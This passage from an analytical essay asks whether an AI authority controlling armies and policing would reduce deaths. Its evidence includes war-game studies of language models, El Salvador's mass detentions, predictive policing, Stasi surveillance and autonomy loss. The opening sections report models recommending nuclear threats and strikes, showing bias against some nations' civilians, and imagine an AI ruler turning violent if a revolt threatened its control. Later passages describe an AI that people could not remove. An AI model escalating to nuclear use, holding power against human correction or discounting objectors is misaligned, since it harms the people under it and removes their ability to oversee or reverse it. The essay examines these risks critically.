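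League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, suspect instead that escalation comes from the objectives the game sets. They gave AI players a border dispute between two nuclear powers and let them set their own goals. The players avoided war, even after one side received extra nuclear weapons. Telling that side to settle the dispute on its own terms led to nuclear strikes. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times, and they also let players write their own moves instead of choosing from a menu as in Payne's games, so they cannot say which difference mattered.

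A much larger test found less nuclear use. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) put 151 scenarios to eight American and Chinese models, varied the countries and the wording, and collected about 380,000 answers. In crises, every model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2 per cent of answers, but threatening to use them in 8 to 22 per cent. These were single multiple-choice questions, with no opponent to respond and no human answers for comparison.

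The models' inconsistency is more worrying than their aggression for anyone hoping that AI would keep the peace reliably. When Jensen and colleagues asked the same crisis question five times, a model gave the same answer every time in only 43 per cent of cases. In 24 per cent, it recommended a nuclear threat or strike on some occasions and something milder on others. Models also chose a nuclear option in 31 per cent of answers when advising North Korea, but in 10 per cent when advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues warn that this difference is not necessarily bias, because countries have different nuclear strategies.

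The results of the blogger Samuel Fitoussi's informal test, *I gave five AIs the nuclear button* (2026), are harder to explain that way. Models had to decide whether to save 1,000 of their own civilians with a strike that would kill 1,000 enemy civilians. Claude Sonnet 5.5 never struck in 32 attempts when the enemy civilians were American, but it struck 27 times each when they were Chinese or Iranian. The more capable Claude Opus 5.5 did not show this bias, so developers may be able to avoid it. But if the authority had such a bias, China and Iran would have good reason not to disarm.

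### A ruler without a rival

Almost all of these games involve rivals, but an AI authority that controlled every army would have none. Payne's models were trying not to lose ground to an equal, and their nuclear threats made the opponent back down only a quarter of the time. An AI authority would rarely need to prove that it was serious, so the high rate of nuclear use in Payne's games is weak evidence about how it would behave. The rate matters more for the years before one AI was in charge, when several countries might rely on competing systems.

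The effect of deadlines may apply better to AI rule. GPT-5.2 was restrained until it was about to lose, and an AI ruler that had been gentle for years might change in the same way if a revolt threatened its control. The closest experiment to rule without a rival is probably Touchent's (2026) *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, in which nine models played a game where only one side had nuclear weapons. Some models recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English, though the language should make no difference to a lone nuclear power's restraint.

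Better results would not prove that an AI was safe to put in charge, either. Matlin (2026) argues in *Position: AI Is Not Ready for Strategic Conflicts* that war games can reveal a model's failures but cannot show that it has none. None of these experiments put an AI in charge, for years, of millions of people with reasons to resist it.

### How much of the toll

The case that AI rule would prevent wars is strongest for invasions. Russia's war against Ukraine accounted for almost two-fifths of deaths in organised violence in 2025. Fearon's theory gives good reason to think that an AI would prevent nearly all deaths from invasions if it could disable any invading army and governments knew it could. The theory cannot show that anyone could build such an AI or rely on it.

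Research on peacekeeping suggests that a trusted guarantor could prevent perhaps half of the civil wars that would otherwise restart after a ceasefire. It provides much less evidence about stopping a new rebellion or a massacre. To save the people killed around El Fasher, an AI authority would have had to disarm a militia during a civil war, and no experiment shows that it could do this without killing many people itself.

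We can only guess whether AI rule would prevent a nuclear war, how many people would die in revolts against it, and whether it could begin peacefully. If it prevented nine-tenths of deaths in organised violence, it would save about 220,000 lives a year at the 2025 level. If a war over the handover killed 10 million people, AI rule would take about 45 years to save as many.

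## Whether AI rule would prevent murders

To prevent most murders, an AI would have to govern ordinary people, because disabling armies' weapons would not stop one person from stabbing another. No society has lived under AI rule, so the closest evidence comes from human governments that became much stronger, El Salvador's mass arrests, and trials of surveillance cameras and crime-prediction software.

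### Europe's long decline

In "Long-Term Historical Trends in Violent Crime" (2003), the criminologist Manuel Eisner used court and coroners' records to estimate European homicide rates since the thirteenth century. England's rate fell from about 23 per 100,000 in the thirteenth and fourteenth centuries to about 7 in the sixteenth and about 1 in the twentieth. Italy's fell more slowly at first, from about 56 to about 47 in the sixteenth century, but was below 2 by the late twentieth. The medieval figures are rough because many records are lost and nobody knows exactly how many people lived in each town.

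In *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011), the psychologist Steven Pinker gave the state much of the credit for the decline in violence. He built on the sociologist Norbert Elias, who thought that Europeans learned to control their tempers as kings took over the use of force. Once royal courts punished killers, families had less need to avenge their dead. Pinker calls the state's control of force Leviathan, after Hobbes's book. Trade also grew, which gave people more reason to keep their neighbours alive.

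Historians disagree about how much of the decline Leviathan explains. Eisner noted that some Italian states had large bureaucracies and police forces for their time but remained very violent. Homicide also rose in most Western countries between the 1960s and the early 1990s, even though their governments were far stronger than any medieval king's. Randolph Roth argued in *American Homicide* (2009) that murder depends less on a government's strength than on whether people trust it and think it legitimate. If Roth is right, an AI authority that most people resented might prevent far fewer murders than its power suggests.

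English courts also killed many people while the murder rate was falling. The historian Philip Jenkins estimated that they executed about 75,000 people between 1530 and 1630, many of them for theft. In a population of around four million, that is about 19 a year per 100,000, more than twice the murder rate. The homicide series leaves out these deaths, so it makes England in those years look much less violent than it was.

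Europe's history makes it believable that an authority able to punish every killer would reduce murder. But Europe's decline in murder took centuries, and people also became richer and learned to read during that time, so we cannot tell from it how much an AI would reduce murder in ten years.

### El Salvador's state of exception

El Salvador got results much faster. For years, two gangs, Mara Salvatrucha (MS-13) and Barrio 18, controlled neighbourhoods across this country of about 6.3 million people. They demanded money from shops and bus companies and often killed people who refused to pay. On 26 March 2022 they killed 62 people. The next day, the Legislative Assembly declared a state of exception at President Nayib Bukele's request.

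Police and soldiers could now arrest people without a warrant. According to Amnesty International's *"Security" Without Rights* (2026), the decree suspended freedom of association, the privacy of messages and the right to a lawyer from the moment of arrest. The police no longer had to bring a detainee before a judge within 72 hours. The measure was supposed to last thirty days, but the Assembly has extended it 57 times, most recently until 27 December 2026, according to Diario Co Latino's *Salvadoreños vivirán otra Navidad bajo el régimen de excepción* (2026).

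This is the closest any country has come to the exchange. The government took away basic freedoms and detained people on weak evidence, and officially recorded murders almost disappeared. These are the official rates, most of them from the series that Galdamez (2025), in *El Salvador Homicide Rate in 2025*, compiled:

| Year | Homicides per 100,000 people | What was happening |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 103.0 | Peak of the gang violence |
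| 2018 | about 53 | Last full year before Bukele took office |
| 2021 | 18.1 | Last full year before the state of exception |
| 2022 | 7.8 | Mass arrests begin in late March |
| 2023 | 2.4 | |
| 2024 | 1.9 | |
| 2025 | 1.3 | |

Inter-American Dialogue's *El Salvador Security and Democracy* (2025) gives the 2018 figure, and Bangkok Post's *War on gangs has lowered homicide rate, govt says* (2026) gives the 2025 rate, which represents 82 killings. The security minister counted 61 murders in 2026 by 17 November, according to Parada's *Gobierno salvadoreño contabiliza 61 homicidios en 2026* (2026). At that pace, the rate for the year would be about 1.1.

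### How much the arrests achieved

More than four-fifths of the fall in El Salvador's murder rate since 2015 came before the state of exception. The rate had already halved when Bukele took office in 2019, and the reasons it kept falling are disputed. Bukele credits a security plan that sent soldiers into gang districts. But *El Salvador Security Situation* (2022), a briefing by the European Union's asylum agency (EUAA), cites a report that his government made deals with MS-13 to reduce killings. The Salvadoran news site El Faro later reported that the massacre of March 2022 followed the collapse of such a deal. If so, part of the earlier decline came from a truce that the gangs could end at any time.

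The arrests still seem to have reduced murders substantially. Santos, Silverio-Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Crime Impacts of El Salvador's Crackdown Policy*, estimated the effect in two ways. First they built a "synthetic" El Salvador, a weighted average of Guatemala, Honduras and Mexico whose murder rate had closely followed the real country's before the crackdown. Afterwards the synthetic rate stayed at about 5 per 100,000 people per quarter, while the real one fell to 1 and then to about 0.5. On this comparison, the crackdown reduced murders by about 80 per cent.

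Their second method compared El Salvador's 14 departments with the 18 in Honduras and gave a reduction of 48 per cent. That figure is probably too high, because Santos and colleagues treated the coefficient from a regression on logarithms, −0.477, as a percentage change, a shortcut that works only for small changes. The exact conversion, 1 − *e*<sup>−0.477</sup>, gives 38 per cent. They attribute about half of the reduction to the detentions, but that share relies on the same shortcut and falls to about a third without it. Fear of arrest and the soldiers on the streets may explain some of the rest.

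A third estimate, in *Has the iron fist against criminal gangs really worked in El Salvador?*, is that Bukele's two main security policies caused almost three-quarters of the decline from 2019 to 2024. That figure includes the effect of the earlier security plan, so it is weaker evidence about mass arrests alone.

The crackdown did not reduce all violence. Street robbery fell by 29 per cent, but Santos and colleagues found no detectable effect on assault. The government could break up the gangs that had organised much of the killing and robbery, but ordinary fights did not depend on gangs. In the first eight months of 2026, prosecutors attributed 20 of the country's 49 murders to "family intolerance".

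### Killings missing from the count

Under earlier governments, El Salvador's police, prosecutors and forensic examiners agreed on a single homicide total that most observers found credible, according to El Salvador Perspectives' *El Salvador's historically low homicide rate* (2022). InSight Crime reported that in 2019 the police stopped counting people who died in clashes with the security forces and bodies found in graves. The official tally also leaves out violent deaths in prison, and the government has kept the underlying data secret since 2022, according to El Salvador Now's *Discrepancy persists in El Salvador's violent death toll since 2022* (2025).

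Some murders are missing from official figures. Natalia Raquel Bernal Gómez disappeared in September 2025 and was found strangled five days later, but El Salvador Now's *The two faces of security* (2025) reports that her death was missing from that month's official homicide count. A spokesman for a police workers' movement says officers file unclear cases as "death pending investigation" and seem not to reclassify them after the forensic examination.

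These omissions matter more now that the official number is so small. A few dozen hidden murders would barely have changed the total for 2015, but could increase the total for 2025 by half. But the omissions could not account for the whole decline. Even if the true number in 2025 were three times the official one, the rate would have been below 4 per 100,000, almost four-fifths lower than in 2021.

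### The people in prison

At the end of 2024, about 1.8 per cent of Salvadorans, and 3.3 per cent of Salvadoran men, were in prison. The imprisonment rate of 1,659 per 100,000 was the highest in the world and more than double the next country's, according to Amnesty International's *The State of the World's Human Rights*. If the whole world imprisoned people at that rate, it would have about 136 million prisoners, almost twelve times as many as it does now.

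El Salvador's government had detained 93,000 people under the state of exception by October 2026 and convicted about 10,500, according to La Nación's *El Salvador mantiene sin juicio al 90% de detenidos*. Nearly 90 per cent were still waiting for a verdict, some after more than four years. The courts have begun to try people in groups, and one trial that opened in December has 564 defendants.

Nobody knows how many of the detainees are innocent. Bukele has acknowledged releasing about 8,000 people, whom officials describe as a "margin of error". The rights group Socorro Jurídico Humanitario thinks a third of all detainees are innocent, which would be about 31,000. Human Rights Watch found that police and soldiers often seemed to arrest people because of their appearance, their background or an anonymous call. Bukele is now considering the early release of 5,000 people who helped the gangs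 occasionally, many of whom may have had no safe way to refuse.

Human rights organisations had documented at least 470 deaths in custody in El Salvador by the end of 2025. According to *Régimen de excepción de Bukele* (Buitrago, 2026), Socorro Jurídico Humanitario had counted 554 by August 2026, and said that 94 per cent of the dead had no ties to gangs and that the true toll might exceed 1,000. Some bodies showed signs of violence, and other prisoners seem to have died because nobody treated them. Human Rights Watch's *World Report 2026* says that nobody appears to have been held accountable. A panel of international jurists found reasonable grounds to believe that the government was committing crimes against humanity, including torture and murder (DPLF, *International jurists present report on crimes against humanity in El Salvador*, 2026).

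By a rough calculation, if the murder rate had stayed at its 2021 level, about 3,700 more people would have died by homicide from 2022 to 2025 than the official figures record. This probably overstates what the crackdown achieved, since the rate was already falling. The government arrested about 24 people for every murder avoided. Of those 24, at least two were innocent if the only innocent people arrested were the 8,000 it released, and about eight were innocent if Socorro Jurídico Humanitario is right.

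One prisoner died for about every eight murders avoided. Some of those prisoners would have died of illness at home, but the documented toll is probably incomplete. About 125 prisoners died each year, more than the number of murders El Salvador officially recorded in either 2024 or 2025. But adding a year's deaths in custody to the murders of 2025 gives a rate of about 3.3 per 100,000, which is more than 80 per cent below the murder rate in 2021. On these figures, the government has prevented many more deaths than it has caused.

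### What Salvadorans think of it

A CID Gallup poll in October 2026 put Salvadoran president Bukele's approval at 94 per cent (Diario El Mundo, *Bukele aprobado por el 94 % de la población*, 2026). *Latest poll results in El Salvador* (Muth, 2026) describes a newspaper poll in which 88.1 per cent approved of him, mostly because of better security. Only 3.1 per cent named arbitrary arrests or disrespect for human rights as one of his main failures.

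Muth, who has written about the country for years, thinks government publicity drowns out much of the criticism. But he reports that almost everyone knows of somebody whom the police wrongly arrested. They also remember when crossing from one gang's territory into another's could get a person killed. Many people seem to have considered the exchange and accepted it, at least while no one in their own family is in prison.

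The polls are weaker evidence of support for the arrests than they look. Bukele's approval has been between 80 and 90 per cent throughout his time in office, including before the state of exception. Pollsters do not interview prisoners, and people may hesitate to criticise a government that can arrest them after an anonymous call. Salvadorans also have an election in February 2027. Even if they are unlikely to remove Bukele then, their approval of him does not show that they would accept a ruler whom nobody could ever remove.

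### Would an AI do better?

An AI might avoid some of El Salvador's mistakes. It could check an anonymous tip against phone records before an arrest, and review 93,000 cases in days instead of leaving people in cells for years. It could also record everything guards did. Whether it would do these things depends on its aims. El Salvador's government could have investigated far more of the deaths in its prisons, but mostly chose not to.

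El Salvador's success may also be hard to repeat. The country is small, and its gangs had known territories and members, many of them tattooed. Ecuador's president declared war on gangs in January 2024, and killings fell that year but rose to a record in 2025. An AI would have more information than Ecuador's army, but drug traffickers with money and foreign suppliers would have more ways to hide than Salvadoran street gangs had.

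In countries where gangs commit few of the murders, mass arrests would prevent far fewer of them. An authority would instead need to notice a violent husband or a quarrel between friends, which would require surveillance and prediction.

### Cameras

"CCTV Surveillance for Crime Prevention" (Eric Piza and colleagues, 2019) combined 76 evaluations of public cameras from four decades. Crime fell by about 13 per cent in places with cameras compared with similar places without them. The effect was largest in car parks, where cameras deter people from stealing cars. Cameras worked better when someone watched the screens than when they only recorded.

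Piza and colleagues found no significant effect of cameras on violent crime. A thief can look for a car that no camera covers, but someone who pulls a knife in a drunken argument probably isn't thinking about cameras. The cameras also covered mainly public places, and a few bored operators cannot watch hundreds of screens.

The result for ordinary cameras shows that being watched is not enough to stop people from attacking one another. The authority's cameras might still prevent murders, because an AI could watch every screen at once, hear a threat in a kitchen and send help within minutes. But the authority would have to intervene, and a drone that arrives four minutes after a shooting can save the victim only if the wound is survivable. Cameras might also reduce murder by making killers nearly certain to be caught, which would deter planned killings more than sudden ones.

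### Predicting where and who

Police forces have used software to predict where crimes will happen and who will be involved. In a Los Angeles trial that George Mohler and colleagues published in 2015, an algorithm chose the areas police patrolled on some days, and human analysts chose them on others. Patrols guided by the algorithm reduced crime by about 7 per cent. But the crimes were burglary and car theft, and several of the researchers had an interest in the company that sold the software. An earlier experiment in Shreveport, Louisiana, found no significant reduction in property crime.

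Predictions about individuals come closer to what the authority would do. In 2013 Chicago's police began using a list of 426 people whom an algorithm rated most likely to be involved in a shooting. Jessica Saunders, Priscillia Hunt and John Hollywood (2016) found that people on the list were no less likely to become victims than similar people who were not on it, but were more likely to be arrested for a shooting, perhaps because detectives used the list to find suspects. Of the 405 people murdered in Chicago over the following year, only three were on the list.

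Later software was much more accurate. Sara Heller and colleagues (2022) trained a model on Chicago police records to predict who would be shot. Of the 500 people it rated at highest risk, almost 13 per cent were shot within 18 months, about 128 times the rate for an average resident. Still, about 87 per cent were not shot, which matters a great deal if the city plans to lock these people up instead of offering them help. Predicting who will kill is even harder.

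### A million people and sixty murderers

Even a far better test would flag mostly innocent people, because murderers are so rare. Suppose that 60 people in a city of 1 million will murder someone in the next year, and that a test flags 90 per cent of them and 1 per cent of everyone else. It would flag 54 future murderers and about 10,000 innocent people, so a flagged person would have only about a 1 in 186 chance of being a future murderer.

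The number of innocent people stays almost the same wherever the authority uses the test, while the number of murderers varies enormously. Assuming one killer for each victim, the results would be:

| Place | Future murderers per million people | Murderers found | Innocent people flagged for each one found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eastern and South-Eastern Asia, 2024 | 9 | 8 | about 1,200 |
| The city in the example | 60 | 54 | about 185 |
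| Latin America and the Caribbean, 2024 | 193 | 174 | about 58 |
| El Salvador, 2015 | 1,030 | 927 | about 11 |

Across the world, such a test would flag about 82 million innocent people, seven times the present prison population.

A test that found 99 per cent of the murderers would find 59 instead of 54, but it would still flag 10,000 innocent people. Reducing false alarms would help much more. If the test wrongly flagged one innocent person in 1,000, it would flag about 1,000, and at one in 10,000 it would flag about 100, still nearly two for every murderer it found. A second test could screen the people whom the first one flagged, but it would probably make some of the same mistakes. For example, both might flag a man who shouts threats he doesn't mean.

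Some murders would also remain unpredictable however much data an AI had. Many people who will kill this year have not yet decided to, and some will kill without ever deciding to, in a fight that neither side expected. Suppose 1,000 men are caught up in a feud and each has a 5 per cent chance of killing someone. A forecaster that estimated this risk correctly could prevent about 50 murders by detaining all of them, but about 950 of the detainees would never have killed anyone.

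The authority could detain fewer people by waiting longer to act. A man who has bought a gun and is driving to his rival's house is far more likely to kill than he was a month earlier, so stopping him then would involve few false alarms. But the authority would have to follow him everywhere and keep a drone close by to wait that long safely. With better AI, it could therefore replace much of the detention in the scenario with closer surveillance, but it would still miss some killings that take only seconds.

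### How large a reduction

El Salvador shows that a government can cut murder by more than half within a couple of years where gangs do most of the killing. No comparable example exists for safer countries, where a larger share of murders happen inside families or without warning.

Suppose AI rule reduced murder by 38 to 80 per cent in Latin America, the Caribbean and sub-Saharan Africa, the range that the Salvadoran data support, and by a quarter everywhere else. The quarter is a guess, and the Salvadoran range may not apply to much of Africa's violence, which has little in common with El Salvador's. On these assumptions, AI rule would prevent 140,000 to 250,000 murders a year, or roughly a third to three-fifths of the world's total. To achieve the scenario's 90 per cent reduction, the authority would have to prevent about 370,000 a year, which it could do only if it also stopped most killings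 in homes.

Gentler programmes such as Oakland's could save some of these lives without AI rule. Deaths caused by the authority would also reduce the gain. If one person died in its custody for every eight murders it prevented, as in El Salvador, that would mean between 17,000 and 31,000 deaths in custody a year.

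## How much loss of freedom and trauma would worsen lives

Most people under AI rule would never have died by violence anyway, so its effect on their quality of life matters most to them. An estimate of that effect has to include both the trauma that AI rule would prevent and the harm it would do.

### Survivors of war and murder

People with post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) relive a terrifying event in nightmares or flashbacks, avoid reminders of it and find it hard to stop watching for danger. *Association of torture and other potentially traumatic events with mental health outcomes* (Steel, Chey and colleagues, 2009) combined 181 surveys of 81,866 refugees and other people affected by war. On average, 30.6 per cent had PTSD and 30.8 per cent had depression, but the rate of PTSD in individual surveys ranged from 0 to 99 per cent. Rates of illness tended to be higher in surveys with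 small samples, non-random samples or questionnaires that people filled in about themselves.

A later study for the World Health Organization, *New WHO prevalence estimates of mental disorders in conflict settings* (Charlson, van Ommeren and colleagues, 2019), used stricter rules for choosing surveys. It estimated that 22.1 per cent of people in places with a war in the previous ten years had a mental disorder at any given time, compared with about 7 per cent of people worldwide. More than half of these cases were mild, but 5.1 per cent of the population had a severe disorder.

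The newest figures are higher because they concern people who have also lost their homes. *Mental health of internally displaced persons* (Kip, Nickerson and colleagues, 2026) reviews studies of people who fled but stayed in their own country, of whom there are about 73.5 million. Among those displaced by armed conflict, 46.3 per cent had PTSD. Only four of the studies, which covered several causes of displacement, measured PTSD very carefully, and their rate was 28.6 per cent. Displaced people had about twice the odds of PTSD of people who had stayed put, most of whom had been through the same war or disaster. An authority that kept the peace by moving people out of dangerous districts might therefore cause some of this harm.

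To compare illnesses, health economists count healthy years lost. A year with a disorder that takes away a fifth of a person's health counts as a fifth of a year lost. By this measure, depression and anxiety take away 48 healthy years per 1,000 people each year in the places that Charlson and colleagues studied, compared with about 8 worldwide, a difference of 4 per cent of a healthy year per person. *Applications of the epidemiological modelling outputs for targeted mental health planning* made similar estimates for Syria in 2015, but it implies a difference of only 1.3 per cent, partly because it left out anxiety disorders other than PTSD.

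These rates can give a rough idea of how much trauma ending war would prevent. *Prevalence and associated factors of depression and posttraumatic stress disorder* cites an estimate that 316 million adult survivors of recent wars had PTSD, major depression or both in 2019. According to *Out of Sight, Out of Mind*, about a third of war survivors have at least one of these conditions, which implies around 930 million adult survivors. If each survivor loses 4 per cent of a healthy year, the average loss across everyone on earth is 0.45 per cent of a year. At the Syrian rate, it is 0.15 per cent. Ending all wars would not bring this gain at once, because trauma can last for many years after a war, though Steel and colleagues found less of it the longer ago the fighting had ended.

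Murder also harms the victim's family. Prolonged grief disorder, in which intense grief persists and keeps someone from resuming normal life, affects between 1.2 and 10 per cent of bereaved people, according to *Testing the cognitive-behavioral model of prolonged grief disorder (PGD)*. After unexpected deaths the rate may be as high as 49 per cent, according to a figure cited in *Exploring the experiences, challenges, and coping strategies of caregivers*. *Mental Health of Homicidally Bereaved Individuals* (Lebel, Lépine and Brillon, 2024) reviewed 35 papers on people who had lost someone to homicide. Factors concerning the criminal justice system came up most often, in 18 of the papers. An authority that solved every murder quickly might spare families some distress.

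Murder is a disaster for the victims' families, but their grief barely changes the world's average quality of life. Suppose each of the 415,000 murders a year leaves five close relatives, and half of those relatives develop prolonged grief that lowers their quality of life by a fifth for ten years. Together they would lose about 2 million healthy years, or 0.025 per cent of a year for each person alive.

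### Detainees and their families

Governments cause some of the trauma that surveys find in war zones. Torture had the strongest link with PTSD of all the factors that Steel and colleagues examined, doubling the odds. The odds were also 60 per cent higher where political terror was worse, that is, where the state killed, tortured or imprisoned more of its own people. An authority that ended a war but ran its prisons as El Salvador does would prevent trauma from the fighting but cause trauma among prisoners.

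The best evidence on detention without trial comes from studies of asylum seekers. *The impact of detention on the health of asylum seekers* (Filges, Bengtsen and colleagues, 2024) identified 14 studies that compared detained asylum seekers with those who stayed free, and combined results from the six most reliable. The average detainee had worse PTSD symptoms than about two-thirds of the comparison group, and worse depression than three-quarters. The gap in PTSD was even wider in the two studies that followed people after release. One study of Australian detention found that the odds of self-harm were 12 to 74 times higher, depending on where the government held people.

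None of these studies assigned people to detention at random, so the detainees may already have differed from the others. Many asylum seekers have also survived war or torture, which could make detention harder to bear. But the detainees resemble the people an AI would detain in that most have not been convicted of anything and many do not know when they will be released.

A prisoner's family suffers too. Christopher Wildeman, Jason Schnittker and Kristin Turney (2012) found that American mothers were more likely to have major depression, and were less satisfied with life, if their children's father had recently gone to prison. The effect on children is less clear. In Ohio, courts assign cases at random to judges, some of whom are harsher than others. Samuel Norris, Matthew Pecenco and Jeffrey Weaver (2021) used this to show that having a parent in prison made children less likely to go to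 prison themselves. Some households may be better off without a violent or criminal parent. But a child is unlikely to benefit when the authority takes away a harmless parent, and most of the people it flagged would be harmless.

### What Stasi informers did to their neighbours

Most people under AI rule would never be detained, but all would be under surveillance. The most useful evidence on how surveillance affects people comes from East Germany. In the 1980s its secret police, the Stasi, had about 142,000 unofficial informers, or 0.84 per cent of the population. These informers kept their ordinary jobs and reported on their friends, neighbours and colleagues.

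*The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance* (Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch, 2019) measures the effects of Stasi surveillance that remained after Germany reunited in 1990. Comparing counties that had many informers with counties that had few could mislead, because the Stasi may have sent more informers to places that were already different. That comparison gives the odd result that people trusted strangers slightly more where there had been more spying.

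To get around this, they used a peculiarity of the East German state. The central government made almost all policy, so its districts had hardly any power of their own, but the Stasi's district offices decided for themselves how to watch their territory. Some recruited many more informers than others. The method had three steps:

1. Pair neighbouring counties that lay on opposite sides of a district border.
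2. Predict how many informers each county had from the average for the rest of its district. This keeps differences due to the district office and removes those due to anything special about the county.
3. Compare people within each pair according to where they lived before the Berlin Wall fell, even if they later moved away.

The paired counties had been similar in the 1920s and 1930s in religion, voting and unemployment, which makes it more likely that the spying caused the later differences. The typical gap between counties, one standard deviation, was 0.14 percentage points, over a third of the average density of active informers. An increase of that size had these effects:

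| Outcome after 1990 | Effect of one standard deviation more spying |
|---|---|
| Trust in strangers | 0.1 standard deviations lower |
| Intention to vote | 4.5 percentage points lower |
| Time spent unemployed | 1.4 percentage points higher |
| Monthly income of people in work | €84 lower, or about 5% |
| Education | 0.28 years less |

People from heavily watched counties took less interest in politics as soon as the dictatorship ended, before they could read their Stasi files, so learning who had spied on them cannot be the main explanation. The income gap between heavily watched and less watched counties opened a few years later. The effects were smaller among people born after 1973, who had spent only part of their childhood under the Stasi.

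Lichter and colleagues also estimated that without any informers, incomes would have been about 17 per cent higher, enough to close almost half the wage gap between East and West Germany. This estimate is much less certain than the results in the table, because there was no county without informers to observe.

An AI's microphones might do less damage than the Stasi did. East Germans had reason to suspect their friends of informing, but people who know that a microphone in the ceiling is listening can still trust each other. Lichter and colleagues think electronic surveillance probably harms trust between people less than informers do, but could still harm trust in institutions. The Stasi also kept people it disliked out of universities and good jobs, which an AI that listened only for murder plots would have no reason to do. But the AI could watch everyone closely, which the Stasi could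 not.

### Do free people rate their lives more highly?

Gallup, a polling company, asks people in about 150 countries to rate their lives from 0, the worst possible, to 10, the best. It also asks whether they are satisfied with their freedom to choose what they do with their lives. In the *World Happiness Report* for 2020, John Helliwell and colleagues compared countries' answers, allowing for differences in income, health, social support, generosity and corruption. A country where everyone was satisfied with their freedom would score about 1.2 points higher than one where nobody was. A fall of 20 percentage points in the share of satisfied people would predict a fall of about a quarter of a point in the average rating.

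Changes over time also link freedom to happiness. Ronald Inglehart and colleagues (2008) found that happiness rose in 45 of 52 countries between 1981 and 2007, and that it tended to rise most where people came to feel they had more choice. But many of those countries were also becoming richer and more tolerant, and being happy may itself make people feel freer.

The question about freedom also does not measure political freedom. In recent years, more than 90 per cent of people in Uzbekistan have said they are satisfied with their freedom to choose, although the country has not had a competitive presidential election since the early 1990s. They may be thinking about whom to marry and where to work. If so, an AI that left those choices alone could rule without elections and hardly affect the answers.

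Researchers can study political freedom on its own in Switzerland, because some cantons let citizens vote directly on many more laws than others do. Bruno Frey and Alois Stutzer (2000) found that people were happier in the more democratic cantons. Foreigners, who live under the same laws but cannot vote on them, benefited less, which suggests that having a say is valuable in itself. However, David Dorn and colleagues (2008) found no reliable effect when they used newer data and accounted for differences between French-speaking and German-speaking cantons.

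People in some authoritarian countries rate their lives quite highly. In the *World Happiness Report* for 2025, the United Arab Emirates scored 6.8 and Saudi Arabia 6.6, while democratic Japan scored 6.1. However, both Gulf states are rich, and people in a dictatorship may be careful about what they tell an interviewer. In China, Darrel Robinson and Marcus Tannenberg (2019) gave people lists of statements and asked only how many they agreed with, so that nobody had to reveal a view about the government. They found that direct questions overstated support for the regime by about 25 percentage points. People probably feel safer answering honestly about their own lives than about the government, but an authority that listened to them at home could change that.

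After the Taliban took power in Afghanistan in August 2021, most of the fighting stopped, and far fewer people died in battle. Yet Afghans' average rating of their lives fell from about 2.4 in 2019 to about 1.3 in 2022, one of the lowest Gallup has ever recorded. The Taliban had shut most girls out of secondary school and many women out of work, but the economy had also collapsed when foreign aid stopped, so nobody can say how much of the fall was due to the loss of freedom.

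### Contentment and lowered hopes

People get used to many misfortunes, but not all. In a 2007 study of German and British households, the psychologist Richard Lucas found that people who became disabled were much less satisfied with life afterwards and recovered little of that loss over the following years. No comparable study has followed people into a life of constant surveillance, so nobody knows whether they would adapt.

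People who became content under AI rule might still have lost something. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Jon Elster discussed the fable of the fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. The fox has what Elster called an adaptive preference: he stops wanting the grapes because he cannot have them, without noticing why. Someone under AI rule might similarly come to think that elections were a waste of time.

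Sen thought this made satisfaction a poor guide to how well people live, because people with no hope of a better life often learn to take pleasure in small mercies. One of his examples was a survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after a terrible famine, in which 48.5 per cent of widowers but only 2.5 per cent of widows said that they were ill or in indifferent health. Widows in India were generally worse off, but they had apparently come to expect so little that they did not think of themselves as ill.

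This idea is easy to misuse. Anyone who disapproves of a way of life can say that the people who enjoy it have given up hope, and an AI could say the same of people who objected to its rule. Elster suggested checking whether preferences change when the choice comes back. If the fox wants the grapes again as soon as someone lowers the branch, he had only adapted to not having them, but if he has tasted them and still doesn't want them, he has learned that he doesn't like them. Nobody could carry out this test under a government that people cannot overturn.

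People adapt to violence as well. Mexico has one of the world's higher murder rates, yet it scored 7.0 in the 2025 report, higher than almost every country in Asia. Murder clearly still harms Mexicans. If satisfaction scores can miss the harm gangs do, they can also miss what people would gain from an authority that got rid of the gangs.

### A gentle loss of autonomy

The legal scholar Joshua Krook thinks people could lose their freedom without drones or detention. In *When Autonomy Breaks* (Krook, 2025), he imagines an AI that acts in people's interests and makes better decisions than they do. At first they ask it what to cook or which job to apply for. As it improves, ignoring its advice and getting a worse result begins to seem foolish. People who rarely decide anything get worse at deciding, which gives them more reason to rely on the AI. Eventually institutions also prefer the AI's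 judgement and resist people who want to use their own.

Krook compares the result to a conservatorship, in which a court appoints a guardian to run the life of someone who cannot manage it. A court can end a conservatorship if the person recovers, but under AI rule all of humanity would have a guardian and would be losing the skills needed to do without one.

Some evidence suggests that such skills can fade quickly. In 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied doctors at four Polish clinics who had begun using AI to spot growths during bowel examinations. When these doctors worked without the AI, they found growths in 22 per cent of patients, compared with 28 per cent before it was introduced. Other changes at the clinics might explain part of the drop, and losing a technical skill is very different from losing the ability to run one's own life.

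Krook holds that losing autonomy is a harm "for which no reward can adequately compensate". He notes that when American slaveholders defended slavery by claiming that enslaved people were happy, Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery, replied that slaves sing most when they are most unhappy. Krook thinks captives cannot be truly happy. This goes too far. Slavery also involved beatings, forced labour and the sale of children, so it cannot show how bad it is to lose autonomy to someone kind. People also often give up some autonomy for a reward, for example when they join an army or a monastery. It is easier to defend the weaker claim that someone can be happy and still lack something important.

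Krook's argument also applies to AI that only gives advice, since people could become just as dependent on it. Some of this loss may therefore happen whether or not anyone accepts the exchange. But under AI rule, people who notice the loss could no longer decide to reverse it.

### Low, middle and high estimates

Any single figure for the loss involves a good deal of guesswork. The estimates below are for the harsh authority, with cameras in homes and detention without appeal, and are averaged over everyone in the world. A loss of 1 per cent means one-hundredth of a healthy year, or 0.1 points on the scale from 0 to 10. Adding losses measured on the two scales assumes that the full range of each represents the same amount of well-being, which is convenient but may be wrong.

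| Source of the change | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less freedom to choose | 0.3% | 1.2% | 6.0% |
| Lower incomes, as under the Stasi | 0 | 0.2% | 0.5% |
| Detention, including harm to families | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.2% |
| Less trauma from war | −0.4% | −0.3% | −0.1% |
| **Average loss in quality of life** | **about 0** | **1.8%** | **7.6%** |

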